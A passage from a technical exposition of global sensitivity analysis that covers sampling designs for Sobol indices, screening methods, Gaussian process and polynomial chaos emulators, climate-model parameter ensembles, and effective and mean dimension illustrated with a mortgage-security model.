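Reuse halves the number of model runs, but it makes the estimates depend on one another. If a radial baseline produces an extreme output, all d squared differences from it tend to be large, and the estimates of all the T_i rise together. This matters a great deal for the estimated sum of the T_i, because its variance is the sum of the individual variances plus twice the covariance of every pair, and 50 inputs have 1,225 pairs. If the covariances more than double the variance, the naive design gives a better estimate of the sum for the same number of runs.

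Whether this happens depends on the function. Hoyt and Owen prove that the covariances in the radial design are zero for an additive function, because each squared difference involves a different input. The radial design then has the same variance as the naive design with about half as many function evaluations. For a product of d independent normal variables with mean zero, the radial estimate has a larger variance than the naive one, by a factor that grows in proportion to d. The naive design is therefore much more efficient when d is large. The extra variance comes from factors with heavy tails, since a single extreme value affects the whole product.

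Winding stairs limits the added variance because it compares each run with at most two others. It can still do worse than the naive design, but it had a lower variance than the radial design in every comparison on a digit-recognition network.

The same dependence helps when ranking inputs. Errors that push the estimates of T_1 and T_2 in the same direction partly cancel in their difference, so the variance of the difference falls as the covariance of the estimates rises. This is a reason to prefer the radial design for ranking, even for functions where it estimates the sum badly.

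### Covering the input space evenly

Independent random points leave some regions empty and crowd others. Two common methods spread them more evenly.

Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each input into N slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different inputs at random. This covers each input evenly, but not necessarily combinations of inputs. That helps to explain why, in Azzini and colleagues' experiment with Latin hypercubes, adding 100 to the Ishigami function made Saltelli's formula much worse for x₁ and x₃ but not for x₂. Redrawing x₂ changes only a one-input term, which the slices average out almost exactly, while redrawing x₁ or x₃ also changes the interaction between them, which the slices do not balance.

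Quasi-random sequences, such as the one Sobol′ introduced in 1967, are deterministic lists of points in which each new point tends to fill a gap left by the earlier ones. They cover both single inputs and combinations of inputs. Puy and colleagues call them the safest choice for a function of unknown behaviour, but add that ordinary random numbers may be more accurate when high-order terms are important. *sensobol* uses quasi-random sequences by default.

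Latin hypercubes also let the analyst estimate all the main effects with a number of runs that does not depend on d. Two replicated hypercubes contain the same N values of each input in different orders. If the analyst reorders the rows of the second so that its values of x₁ match those of the first, each pair of rows shares x₁ and, apart from chance, nothing else. Comparing the outputs within these pairs gives an estimate of S₁. Reordering the same rows to match x₂ gives an estimate of S₂, and so on for the other inputs, without new runs. The total is 2N runs, or 2,000 for 50 inputs and N = 1,000, instead of 52,000.

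The method gives no total effects, and it again estimates small indices poorly. *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* tested it on a function in which seven of the ten inputs had indices of only 0.0006. With N = 200, at least one of the seven received an estimate above 0.10 in 40% of the repetitions. The paper therefore proposes a second stage, which uses another N runs for each input with a small or moderate estimate and also gives that input's total effect. Applying it to nine inputs brought the total to 2,200 runs and removed these large overestimates.

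The second stage helped less when interactions dominated. In another function with ten inputs, each input had a main effect of 0.02 and a total effect of 0.82. With 1,200 runs, the typical error in a main effect was about 0.05, more than twice the effect, whether the authors used two stages or spent all the runs on the first.

### Comparing formulas for the total effect

Jansen's formula has many competitors, and how they rank depends on the test used. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) therefore randomised the test. For each of 18,432 simulations, they randomly chose the number of inputs (3 to 100), the number of runs (10 to 1,000), the input distributions and the sampling method. They also built a new test function from ten basic shapes, with 30–50% of the possible pair interactions and 10–30% of the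 three-way ones. They compared eight formulas on how well each formula ranked the inputs and how close its estimates came to the true values.

Four of the eight ranked the inputs well, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between the estimated and true ranks:

- Jansen's formula.
- A formula due to Janon and to Monod, which is based on the correlation between f(A) and f(H_i).
- The symmetric formula of Azzini and Rosati.
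- A formula by Razavi and Gupta, which uses a different design with several points along each of many lines.

Three others had medians of about 0.35, and the last had a median of about 0.2. The first three formulas in the list were also the most accurate at estimating the values themselves. Razavi and Gupta's formula was among the least accurate at this, with a few enormous errors. One of the poor performers is named after Saltelli, but it is an older formula for the total effect, not the main-effect formula given above.

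The poor formulas sometimes reversed the true order of the inputs. In many of those cases, a large share of their estimates were impossible, either below 0 or above 1. These formulas can produce such estimates because they subtract one noisy quantity from another of similar size. Jansen's formula averages squares, so its estimates cannot be negative.

For ranking, Jansen's formula reached a correlation of about 0.9 with only 2 to 20 runs per input, and an almost perfect one with 40 to 60. The proportion of active interactions did not affect any formula, but strongly skewed input distributions made the best formulas less accurate.

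The benchmark has two limitations. No test function had interactions among more than three inputs. Because the functions had no exact indices, Puy and colleagues used the values from Jansen's formula with a larger sample as the true values. This could favour Jansen's formula slightly, although it can hardly explain a gap between 0.9 and 0.35.

### Error bars and convergence

Analysts usually estimate the sampling error with the bootstrap. They draw N rows with replacement from the existing N, keeping each row's outputs from **A**, **B** and the hybrids together, and recompute the indices. After about a thousand repetitions, the spread of the results gives a confidence interval without new runs.

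Puy and colleagues used 10,240 runs to estimate the main and total effects of the inputs to an eight-input test function. For x₁, they estimated a main effect of 0.72 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.85) and a total effect of 0.80 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.87). Both estimates are close to the exact values, 0.716 and 0.787. But the intervals overlap, so on their own they do not establish that x₁ interacts with any other input. The interval for the main effect is almost twice as wide as the one for the total effect, although both come from the same runs.

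*sensobol* also provides a check that uses a dummy input, which the function ignores, so any nonzero index for the dummy is numerical error. In the same example, the total effect of x₃ was 0.035, with an interval from 0.030 to 0.039. This was below the dummy's total effect, so Puy and colleagues could not distinguish it from error. The exact value is 0.034, so the check was too strict. They used Jansen's formula for x₃, but that formula gives a dummy exactly zero, because redrawing an ignored input doesn't change the output. The dummy's index must therefore have come from a different formula, and the comparison is fair only if both indices come from the same one.

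The number of runs needed depends on what the analyst wants to know. Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, analysed three models of river flow, using the agreement between simulated and observed flow as the output. They considered the sensitivity indices stable when the widest 95% bootstrap interval was narrower than 0.05, and the ranking stable when the important inputs moved by less than one place, on average, between almost any two bootstrap samples.

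| Runs needed for | HyMod, 5 inputs | HBV, 13 inputs | SWAT, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by S_i | 1,400 | 30,000 | 416,000 |
| Values of S_i | 210,000 | 225,000 | over 520,000 |
| Ranking by T_i | 3,500 | 112,500 | 130,000 |
| Values of T_i | 350,000 | 450,000 | over 520,000 |

Rankings settled sooner than values in every model, by a factor of 100 or more for HyMod but only about 4 for the total effects of HBV. The ranking of SWAT's inputs by main effect settled late because unimportant inputs kept changing places, though the order of the most important inputs had settled much earlier. Sarrazin and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of inputs and the number of runs needed, and they advise checking convergence in each study instead of relying on a standard sample size. They also warn that the bootstrap can misjudge the error in small samples, which may not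 contain enough information about the function.

The run counts for T_i are probably higher than necessary, because Sarrazin and colleagues used the older Saltelli formula, which did badly in the benchmark. Jansen's formula might have converged sooner. Even so, the 52,000 runs in the earlier example are at most a tenth of what the 50-input model needed for stable values.

Finding the inputs that can safely be fixed also took many runs, 208,000 for SWAT, even though it requires precise estimates only for the inputs with small total effects. The common rule of fixing every input with a total effect below 0.01 set too high a cut-off for SWAT. When Sarrazin and colleagues applied it, the distribution of the output clearly changed. Morris screening, a coarser method based on average changes in the output, gave stable results for the unimportant inputs after 5,100 runs. That is still about ten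 times the 500 runs available for CATHARE2, so analysts of such slow simulators often fit an emulator and compute the indices from it.

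## Screening and emulators when only a few hundred runs are affordable

An analyst who can run a slow simulator only a few hundred times usually starts with screening, a coarse experiment that finds inputs with so little effect that the analyst can hold them constant. The analyst then runs the simulator at settings spread over the remaining inputs, fits a fast statistical model (the emulator) to the results, and computes the Sobol indices from the emulator. Both screening and emulation can miss interactions. Screening can discard an input that matters only in combination with others, and an emulator captures only the interactions that its form allows and its training runs reveal.

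### Elementary effects

The most common screening method still changes one input at a time, but from many starting points. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed it for deterministic simulators with a moderate to large number of inputs. The analyst rescales every input to run from 0 to 1, divides each range into a few levels, and then builds a trajectory:

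1. Pick a random point on the grid and run the simulator there.
2. Change one input by a fixed step Δ and run the simulator again. The change in the output divided by Δ is the elementary effect of that input.
3. Leave that input at its new value, change another one, and continue until every input has changed once.

A trajectory is a winding-stairs design that stops after d steps. It takes d + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect for each input, so R trajectories take R(d + 1) runs. Analysts usually choose R between about 5 and 15. Ten trajectories through the 27 inputs of CATHARE2 would take 280 runs.

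The analyst then summarises the R elementary effects of each input by their mean μ, their standard deviation σ and the mean of their absolute values, μ*. Using absolute values prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. In the product x₁x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1, raising x₁ increases the output when x₂ is positive and decreases it when x₂ is negative. The slopes average to zero, but their absolute values average 0.5. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) write in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* that μ* can rank inputs much as the total effect T_i does, although nobody had proved a formal link between the two. They add that the step Δ is usually a large part of the input's range, so the method misses any feature of the function much narrower than Δ.

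A large σ means that an input's effect varies across the input space. This can happen because the output is nonlinear in that input or because other inputs change its effect. For example, when x₁ and x₂ are both uniform between 0 and 1, the slope with respect to x₁ is 2x₁ for the function x₁² and 2x₂ for the function 2x₁x₂. For very small steps, both slopes have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so x₁ has the same μ, μ* and σ in the first function, which has no interaction, as in the second, which has a strong one. A later refinement, *An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening*, limits the proportion of false discoveries but still treats interaction and nonlinearity as a single category.

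The ambiguity disappears for inputs with only two settings. Such an input can change only from one value to the other, so its effect can vary only if other inputs alter it. In the temperature table, the two effects of raising A, 20 and 120 degrees, have a mean μ of 70 and a standard deviation σ of 50. If both settings are equally likely, the variance due to A alone is μ²/4 = 1,225 and the variance due to its interactions is σ²/4 = 625, the same values as in the functional ANOVA. These formulas also hold for a neural network when a researcher keeps or ablates each component independently with equal probability.

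### Screening inputs in groups

Even a single trajectory requires at least one run for every input. *Sequential Bifurcation* (Bettonvil, 1989) described a method that tests inputs in groups, much like a binary search. The analyst first runs the simulator with every input low and then with every input high. If the output hardly changes, no input matters. Otherwise, a run with half of the inputs high and the rest low shows how much of the change comes from each half. The analyst drops any group with a small effect and keeps splitting those with a large one.

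If only one of 281 inputs matters, this takes at most 11 runs, compared with 282 for one Morris trajectory. *Factor Screening in Simulation Experiments* describes an actual simulation of the greenhouse effect with 281 inputs, built for politicians who wanted to start by legislating on only a few of them. The saving shrinks as more inputs matter, because the analyst has to track down each one separately.

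The method depends on all inputs affecting the output in the same direction. If one input in a group raises the output by 100 and another lowers it by 100, the group seems to have no effect and the analyst discards both. Analysts can avoid this by defining "high" for each input as the setting that raises the output, but they must know the direction of each input's effect beforehand, which is hard with hundreds of inputs.

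Interactions cause a different error. In the temperature table, the change from both inputs low to both high is 150 degrees. If the analyst raises A first, the method assigns 20 degrees to A and 130 to B. If the analyst raises B first, it assigns 30 to B and 120 to A. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) describes a remedy that pairs each run with its mirror image, with high and low swapped for every input. If low is coded as −1 and high as +1, reversing both signs leaves the product of two inputs unchanged, so subtracting the mirror run removes all pair interactions.

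In the table, half the difference between the run with both inputs high and the run with both low is 75, which is the sum of the two main effects. Half the difference between the run with only A high and its mirror image is −5, which is A's main effect minus B's. The main effects are therefore 35 for A and 40 for B, as in the ANOVA. If the mirrored and unmirrored versions select different inputs, interactions are present.

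Even with mirror runs, a screening method can discard an input that acts only through interactions. *Testing the assumptions of sequential bifurcation* lists the heredity assumption, which is that an input with no important effect of its own has no important interactions either. The input x₃ of the Ishigami function violates this assumption, so a method that relies on it could discard x₃ despite its total effect of 0.244.

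### Bounds from derivatives

Derivative-based measures replace Morris's large steps with slopes. The analyst draws random settings of all the inputs and computes the slope with respect to each input at every setting. The main measure is the mean squared slope, ν_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)²]. Unlike μ*, it has a proven relationship to the total effect:

T_i ≤ C_i ν_i / Var(Y)

The constant C_i depends only on the distribution of input i. It is (b − a)²/π² for an input distributed uniformly between a and b, and σ_i² for a normal input with variance σ_i². Sobol′ and Kucherenko proved the bound for these two cases, and Lamboni and colleagues extended it to a wide class of continuous distributions.

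The proof adds together all the ANOVA terms that involve x_i. Their sum has the same slope with respect to x_i as the whole function, since no other term contains x_i. It also averages to zero over x_i, whatever the other inputs are. The variance of a function of one variable is at most a constant times its mean squared slope, by a Poincaré inequality. Applying this to the sum as a function of x_i, at each setting of the other inputs, and then averaging over those settings gives the bound.

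A small ν_i therefore guarantees a small T_i, so the analyst can safely fix the input, but T_i can be small even when ν_i is large. Kucherenko and Iooss computed the bound for the eight-input test function used earlier to illustrate bootstrap intervals. For each of the last four inputs, T_i is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.0005, which is low enough to discard them. For the first input, T_i is 0.79 and the bound is 3.8, which is uninformative because no index can exceed 1.

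For strongly curved functions, the bound can be useless even for ranking inputs. In the Ishigami function, C_i is 4 for every input, and the bounds for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2.2, 7.1 and 3.2. The true total effects are 0.56, 0.44 and 0.24, so x₁, the most important input, has the lowest bound. A rapidly oscillating function can have a large mean squared slope even if its values stay within a narrow range.

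*On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) notes that some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite constant C_i. It addresses this by multiplying the squared slope by a weight that depends on x_i, which can also tighten a loose bound. For a function linear in a uniform input, one weighted bound in the survey by Kucherenko and Iooss is exact, while the ordinary bound is 22% too high.

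A similar bound applies to pairs of inputs. It is the mean square of ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j, the rate at which the slope for one input changes with the other, multiplied by C_i C_j. It limits the combined variance of all terms that contain both inputs, including the higher-order ones. For the product of two uniform inputs between 0 and 1, the interaction has a variance of 0.0069 and the bound is 0.0103. A bound near zero shows that two inputs barely interact, so the analyst can leave their interaction out of an emulator.

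Estimating slopes from small changes in each input takes N(d + 1) runs, the same as a radial design, although N can often be smaller. Adjoint code, which works backwards from the output to all the inputs, greatly reduces the computation. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, computing all d slopes this way takes at most four to six times as much computation as one run, however many inputs there are. Few large simulators have adjoint code, but every neural network trained by gradient descent does, because backpropagation is the same technique. The guarantee does not apply to ablation, because it assumes a continuous input, and the slope at one end of a range does not determine the effect of moving to the other end.

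### Fitting a Gaussian process

Screening and emulator training share the same budget of runs, so analysts would like to use the screening runs to train the emulator too. Morris's grid is poorly suited to this because many of its points coincide once the analyst drops the unimportant inputs. mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, part of a software toolkit's documentation, describes an alternative that measures the inputs' effects using small, randomly rotated clusters of points. These points remain distinct, so every run can help train the emulator.

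The usual emulator is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It starts from the assumption that similar settings give similar outputs. A common choice for the correlation between the outputs at two settings z and z′ is

C(z, z′) = exp(−Σ (z_i − z′_i)² / 2l_i²)

The length scale l_i determines how far input i must change before the output becomes unrelated to its earlier value, so an input with a very long length scale hardly affects the output.

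To fit the process, the analyst runs the simulator on a space-filling design such as a Latin hypercube, rescales the outputs to have mean zero and variance one, and estimates the length scales from the results. The prediction at a new setting is a weighted sum of the outputs from the training runs. Suppose there is one input, with a length scale of 1, and a single run gave an output of 1. At a distance of 0.5 from that run, the prediction is 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.47. At a distance of 3, it is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1.00. Far from the training runs, the prediction returns to the overall mean and its standard deviation grows. At the training runs, the emulator reproduces a deterministic simulator's outputs exactly, as *Statistical emulation of a tsunami model for sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification* (2012) explains.

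The emulator takes a fraction of a second per evaluation, so an analyst could apply the pick-freeze design to it, but Oakley and O'Hagan showed in 2004 that much of this sampling is unnecessary. The main-effect term for x_i is the average prediction over all the other inputs. Because the correlation above is a product of one factor per input, that average reduces to one-dimensional integrals, which a computer can evaluate almost exactly. According to the tsunami paper, Oakley and O'Hagan concluded that this approach needs far fewer simulator runs than random sampling.

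Uncertainty in the emulator carries over to the indices. To measure it, the analyst draws many functions from the fitted process and computes the indices of each. These functions all match the training runs but differ elsewhere, so the spread of the indices shows how much uncertainty comes from the limited number of runs. The spread does not account for errors in the assumptions, such as using a smooth process when the output has a sudden jump.

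Using only the average prediction tends to hide weak or complicated interactions, though it would be simpler. Where there are too few runs to establish an effect, the functions give different estimates of it and their average is nearly flat.

### Reading indices from polynomial coefficients

A polynomial chaos expansion writes the output as a weighted sum of polynomials in the inputs. The analyst chooses polynomials that suit the input distributions, so that each one except the constant has mean zero and variance one, and no two are correlated. The output variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant's. Sudret pointed out in 2008 that the Sobol indices follow from these coefficients without further sampling. S_i is the sum of the squared coefficients of the polynomials that contain only x_i, divided by the output variance. T_i is calculated the same way, but includes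 every polynomial that contains x_i.

The temperature table gives the smallest possible example. With a and b equal to −1 for low and +1 for high, the output is

Y = 650 + 35a + 40b + 25ab

The squares of the last three coefficients are 1,225, 1,600 and 625, the variances found earlier.

Analysts estimate the coefficients by regression, so the number of runs limits how many polynomials the expansion can include. For 27 inputs, there are 406 polynomials up to degree two and 4,060 up to degree three. With 500 runs, ordinary regression can fit only the smaller set, which contains no interactions among three inputs. Sparse regression can search the larger set if few of the coefficients matter.

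If derivatives are available, they supply additional data. *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021) uses functions chosen so that the same coefficients can be estimated from either the output or its derivatives. The paper cites earlier work in which the derivative-based estimates gave particularly good approximations of small Sobol indices, which are the ones random sampling estimates worst.

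### Interactions missing from the emulator

Suppose an analyst fits an additive emulator, one with no interaction terms, to the temperature table. The best fit is 650 ± 35 ± 40, which predicts 575, 655, 645 and 725 °C. The main effects computed from this emulator are 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B, which add up to one and so suggest that there is no interaction. The true values are 0.36 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.18 for the interaction. Drawing more samples from the emulator would not reveal the mistake, because the emulator itself is additive.

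The mistake shows up when the analyst compares the predictions with simulator runs. The usual score is

Q² = 1 − (mean squared prediction error) / (variance of the output)

computed on runs that the analyst held out of the fitting. A perfect emulator scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores about 0. In the example, every prediction is wrong by 25 degrees, so Q² over the four settings is 1 − 625/3,450, or 0.82. The missing 0.18 is the share of the interaction.

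The Q² of an additive emulator sets an upper limit on the share of variance due to interactions. Even the best additive emulator cannot explain interactions, so its Q² cannot exceed the sum of the S_i, apart from sampling error in the held-out runs. If an additive emulator scores 0.95, interactions account for at most about 5% of the variance. Similarly, the share left unexplained by an emulator restricted to main effects and pairwise interactions is an upper limit on the total share of all terms of order three and above.

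An emulator may score low because it is missing interactions or because it had too few runs to learn the terms it contains. The analyst can add pair terms and check whether the held-out error falls, or add runs and check whether it keeps falling. The check has to use held-out runs because 45 inputs form 990 pairs, and adding some of those pair terms will improve the fit to a few hundred training runs by chance.

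An ordinary Gaussian process doesn't exclude any terms in advance, but with few runs it may still fail to learn the complicated ones, so its indices need the same check. *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification* (2026) fitted Gaussian processes to a weather model and tested them on a held-out fifth of the runs. Prediction errors were low for wind speed, wind direction and temperature. The main and total effects also stopped changing as the number of samples from the emulator grew. Only the held-out comparison tests whether the emulator resembles the weather model, because the indices of a bad emulator also converge.

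### Arctic sea ice from 139 runs

Climate scientists call a set of runs with different parameter values a perturbed parameter ensemble. *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles* (Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues, 2025) describes global climate ensembles that vary from 3 to more than 70 parameters and simulate periods from a few days to 100 years. Most have far too few runs for pick-freeze sampling, so researchers train an emulator and evaluate it millions of times.

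Tezaur, Peterson and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis using the ultra-low resolution Energy Exascale Earth System Model*, applied this approach to E3SM, the climate model of the US Department of Energy. They varied nine parameters of the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice together and recorded six properties of the Arctic climate. Each run simulated 75 years, and they analysed the last 25. To make the runs feasible, they used a very coarse grid, with atmospheric cells of 7.5 degrees, which made the model run more than 100 times as fast as the standard version. The completed runs still took about a million processor hours, but they estimated that the standard grid would have needed 114 million.

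Of the 212 runs with perturbed parameters, 138 reached the final year, and one run with the default values brought the total to 139. About a third of the perturbed runs failed. If failures were more common for some combinations of parameters, the emulator had to extrapolate there, and the indices still treat those combinations as no less likely than the others.

Tezaur and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to each output and computed the indices of 1,000 functions drawn from it. Four parameters of the cloud scheme had larger total effects than the other five for every output and season, after allowing for the uncertainty. The intervals of the leading parameters often overlapped, so it was not always clear which mattered most.

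In one of the results for sea surface temperature, a cloud parameter that affects the balance between two cloud types had a main effect below 3% but a total effect above 20%. An analyst who kept only parameters with large main effects would have discarded it. For the volume of sea ice in spring, the interaction between this parameter and one that controls cloud brightness contributed more than another of the four cloud parameters did alone.

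Tezaur and colleagues found no strong interactions among three or more parameters. That finding depends heavily on the smoothness built into the emulator, because they had only 139 runs, and a grid with just three values of each parameter would need 19,683. Their intervals also leave out the effect of the simulation's coarse grid, since every run used it.

### An emulator built from small terms

In *A simple emulator that enables interpretation of parameter-output relationships*, Yang, Elsaesser and colleagues (2025) limited interactions to three parameters at most by building their emulator, sage, as a sum of Gaussian process predictions that each depend on one, two or three parameters. They also fixed the length scales at large values instead of estimating them, because flexible processes tended to fit noise with few runs.

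The program builds the sum in stages:

1. It finds the single parameter that best predicts the output, subtracts the prediction, and repeats the search on what remains. With 45 parameters, it selects 33 such terms.
2. It ranks all pairs by how much better a joint prediction works than two separate ones, and adds the best 15. It then adds 11 groups of three in a similar way.
3. It has used only 80% of the training runs so far. It now tests the terms on the other 20%, drops those that do not reduce the error, and fits the rest again to all the training runs.

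Yang, Elsaesser and colleagues tested sage on two ensembles that each varied 45 parameters. For the NASA model ModelE3, they trained it on 611 one-year runs, held out 140, and compared it with a neural network with no restriction on interactions. The two methods' R², which measures the same thing here as Q², differed by no more than 0.05 for 20 of the 33 outputs. The network was clearly better for 11 outputs, by up to 0.32, and sage was clearly better for two.

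Most of what sage explained came from single parameters, and pairs usually contributed more than groups of three. The paper measures each contribution by how much it reduces the typical prediction error, not by its share of variance. For the total amount of ice in the atmosphere, the error fell from 1 to 0.28, which leaves only 8% of the variance unexplained because variance is the square of the error. Three pairs that shared one parameter accounted for 0.09 of that fall, or about 6% of the variance if they came last. Pairs enter after the single parameters, when the error is already smaller, so this measure makes them look larger relative to the single terms than Sobol indices would.

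Much of the network's advantage on the 11 outputs where it did better had a cause other than higher-order interactions. Many of the outputs measured disagreement with satellite observations using squared differences, so a parameter setting that gives too much cloud can have the same value as one that gives too little, which hides a simple relationship. When sage could also use its own predictions of the easier outputs, its score improved for 10 of the 11. Squaring can also create interactions. For example, the square of x₁ + x₂ contains the term 2x₁x₂.

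The paper concludes that individual parameters and pairs dominate the relationships that an emulator captures. The comparison supports that conclusion for relationships learnable from about 600 runs, but it cannot rule out complicated interactions in the variance that neither method explained, because the neural network had the same limited data. Yang, Elsaesser and colleagues similarly note that an emulator adds its own errors to indices computed from emulated data, and that analysts who ignore these errors are likely to read too much into the results.

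They also tested how screening would affect the neural network's predictions. They kept the 13 parameters that each reduced the error for at least one output by more than 0.05, and retrained the network on those alone. Its predictions stayed as good for outputs with a few dominant parameters but became consistently worse for others, such as the fraction of sunlight that the planet reflects. Parameters with negligible individual effects can still matter together, so an analyst who discards many of them should check their total effect as a group.

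### How many runs an ensemble needs

Carslaw and colleagues suggest about 5 to 10 runs per parameter for a useful emulator. Two of the ensembles below exceed that range, and the other two fall within it.

| Ensemble | Parameters | Runs | Runs per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3SM, coarse grid | 9 | 139 | 15 |
| ModelE3, runs used for sage | 45 | 751 | 17 |
| CAM6, runs used for sage | 45 | 262 | 6 |
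| UKESM1 | 37 | 221 | 6 |

The CAM6 ensemble shows that the rule does not guarantee accurate predictions. Sage and the neural network both predicted CAM6 much less accurately than they predicted ModelE3, and for some outputs their predictions were less accurate than using the mean. CAM6 had fewer runs, two of which were extreme, and the results depended strongly on which runs were held out. Both methods improved after Yang, Elsaesser and colleagues removed the extreme runs and predicted global averages instead of scores.

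The number of runs needed also depends on the output and on which terms the analyst wants to estimate. For one measure of the heat that ModelE3 radiates to space, accuracy stopped improving after 300 training runs. For the strength of a tropical circulation in winter, accuracy rose by almost 15 percentage points between 300 and 400 runs. In both cases, the contribution of the six most important terms changed little after the first 100 or 200 runs, so most of the additional runs went towards learning weaker terms. Yang, Elsaesser and colleagues recommend adding runs in batches of about 100 and checking the held-out error after each batch.

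Emulation itself can take substantial computing time when analysts want a separate result for every place on a map. Ghosh and Regayre (2025), in *Optimizing Gaussian Process Emulation and Generalized Additive Model Fitting*, used the 221 runs of the British model UKESM1 to train 9,996 emulators, one for each of 833 grid boxes in each month of a year. They evaluated every emulator at a million settings and fitted an additive model to the results to see how much each parameter contributed. They cut the time for their benchmark from about 16,800 seconds to 665 by running these tasks in parallel and using faster software, with practically identical results.

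A million emulated points nearly eliminate the sampling error, but they contain no more information about the climate model than the 221 runs did. The additive model in the last step has only one term for each parameter, so any interaction the Gaussian process learned ends up in the residual. An analyst can find the size of that interaction by computing the total effects from the same emulators.

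## Effective dimension and mean dimension

An emulator with only single and pair terms works well if higher-order terms account for little of the variance. Researchers in numerical integration also needed to know whether simpler terms were enough when they averaged functions of hundreds of inputs, and they developed two summaries that sensitivity analysts now use too. Effective dimension is the number of inputs, or the highest order of terms, needed to account for nearly all of the variance. Mean dimension is the average order of the terms, weighted by each term's share of the variance.

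### A mortgage model with 360 inputs

A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a pool of mortgages. Its value depends on future interest rates, which affect how much a later payment is worth today and how many borrowers repay early. *Valuation of Mortgage-Backed Securities in a Distributed Environment* (Surkov, 2004) describes a standard model of 30-year mortgages. Each month, the model multiplies the interest rate by a random factor, calculates what fraction of borrowers repay early at the new rate, and adds that month's discounted payments to a running total. The inputs are the 360 monthly random numbers, and the security's estimated value is the average total over many runs.

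Paskov and Traub reported in 1995 that quasi-random points worked very well for valuations of this kind. This was surprising because the usual error bounds for such points are far too large to be useful with 360 inputs. In 1997, Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen proposed in *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension* that the functions had a low effective dimension. They estimated that main effects made up 99.96% of the variance in one version of the model and 94.1% in a harder version, according to *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (Owen, 2026).

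Owen (2017), in *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives*, explains that they inferred the 99.96% by comparing the errors of Latin hypercube sampling and plain random sampling, so they did not need to estimate 360 separate indices. Latin hypercube sampling removes almost all the error from one-input terms but leaves the error from interactions. If interactions account for 0.04% of the variance, the variance of the error should fall by a factor of about 2,500, compared with only 17 if they account for 5.9%.

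### Counting inputs or counting orders

Caflisch and colleagues defined effective dimension in two senses. Let S_u be the share of variance due to the term for a set of inputs u, and let |u| be the number of inputs in u.

- **The truncation dimension** is the smallest s for which the terms that use only the first s inputs hold at least 99% of the variance: Σ S_u ≥ 0.99, summed over the sets u within {1, …, s}.
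- **The superposition dimension** is the smallest s for which the terms of order s or lower hold at least 99% of the variance: Σ S_u ≥ 0.99, summed over the sets with |u| ≤ s.

The superposition dimension is 1 for the first version of the mortgage model and at least 2 for the harder version. The truncation dimension can be large even without interactions. If 360 inputs contributed equally to an additive function, its superposition dimension would be 1 and its truncation dimension would be 357.

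Paskov estimated a kind of truncation dimension for ten parts of a mortgage security, based on the error in the average rather than variance. The estimates ranged from 42 to 338, which Owen calls not especially small. Quasi-random points can therefore succeed on such problems even when many inputs matter. Their success can come from low-order terms, because the points cover small combinations of inputs evenly.

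Both dimensions depend on how the analyst defines the inputs. Suppose a contract pays an amount that depends only on a share's price in the final month. If each input is one month's price change, every input matters. The Brownian bridge instead uses the first random input to set the final price, the second to set the price halfway through, and later ones to fill in the gaps. The possible price paths and their probabilities stay the same, but now only the first input matters.

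Surkov found that, with a Brownian bridge, both versions of the mortgage model had a truncation dimension of 25 at the 99% threshold. At the 95% threshold, it was 9 for the nearly additive version and 17 for the harder one. Two functions can therefore differ greatly even if they have the same effective dimension at a given threshold.

The 99% threshold comes from numerical integration. Owen explains that a method that handles 99% of the variance much better than random sampling could reduce the variance of the error 100-fold, even if it does no better on the remaining 1%. An improvement that large is hard for users to ignore. The threshold has no special meaning for an analyst who wants to know which interactions exist.

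### Why the total effects add up to the mean dimension

Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, describe the mean dimension as an expected value. The shares S_u are non-negative and add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities. If an analyst draws a set of inputs at random with these probabilities, the mean dimension is the expected size of the set:

mean dimension = Σ |u| S_u

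The superposition dimension is the 99th percentile of the same distribution of set sizes, as *Are Quasi-Monte Carlo algorithms efficient for two-stage stochastic programs?* (2013) points out.

Liu and Owen (2006), in *Estimating mean dimensionality of analysis of variance decompositions*, linked the mean dimension to the Sobol indices. The proof is a matter of counting. T_i includes the share of every term that involves input i, so a term with |u| inputs appears in exactly |u| of the T_i:

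Σ T_i = Σ |u| S_u

For CATHARE2, 27 total-effect indices would be enough to find the average order of the 134 million possible terms, without estimating any term separately.

The superposition dimension is harder to estimate because it depends on how much variance comes from terms of each order. *Sobol' Indices* (Owen, 2016) gives formulas for the combined variance of all one-input terms and of all pairs. The formula for pairs takes about 2d runs per sample instead of a separate comparison for each pair. Subtracting both variances from the total leaves the variance of all terms of order three and above.

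Mean dimension also distinguishes functions that have the same superposition dimension. Suppose pairwise interactions account for 2% of the variance in one function and 100% in another, and neither has higher-order terms. Both functions have a superposition dimension of 2, but their mean dimensions are 1.02 and 2.

### From additive functions to products

An additive function has only one-input terms, so its mean dimension is 1. In the Ishigami function, one-input terms account for 0.756 of the variance and the interaction between x₁ and x₃ accounts for 0.244. Its mean dimension is 0.756 + 2 × 0.244, or 1.24, which is also the sum of the three total effects. Its superposition dimension is 2.

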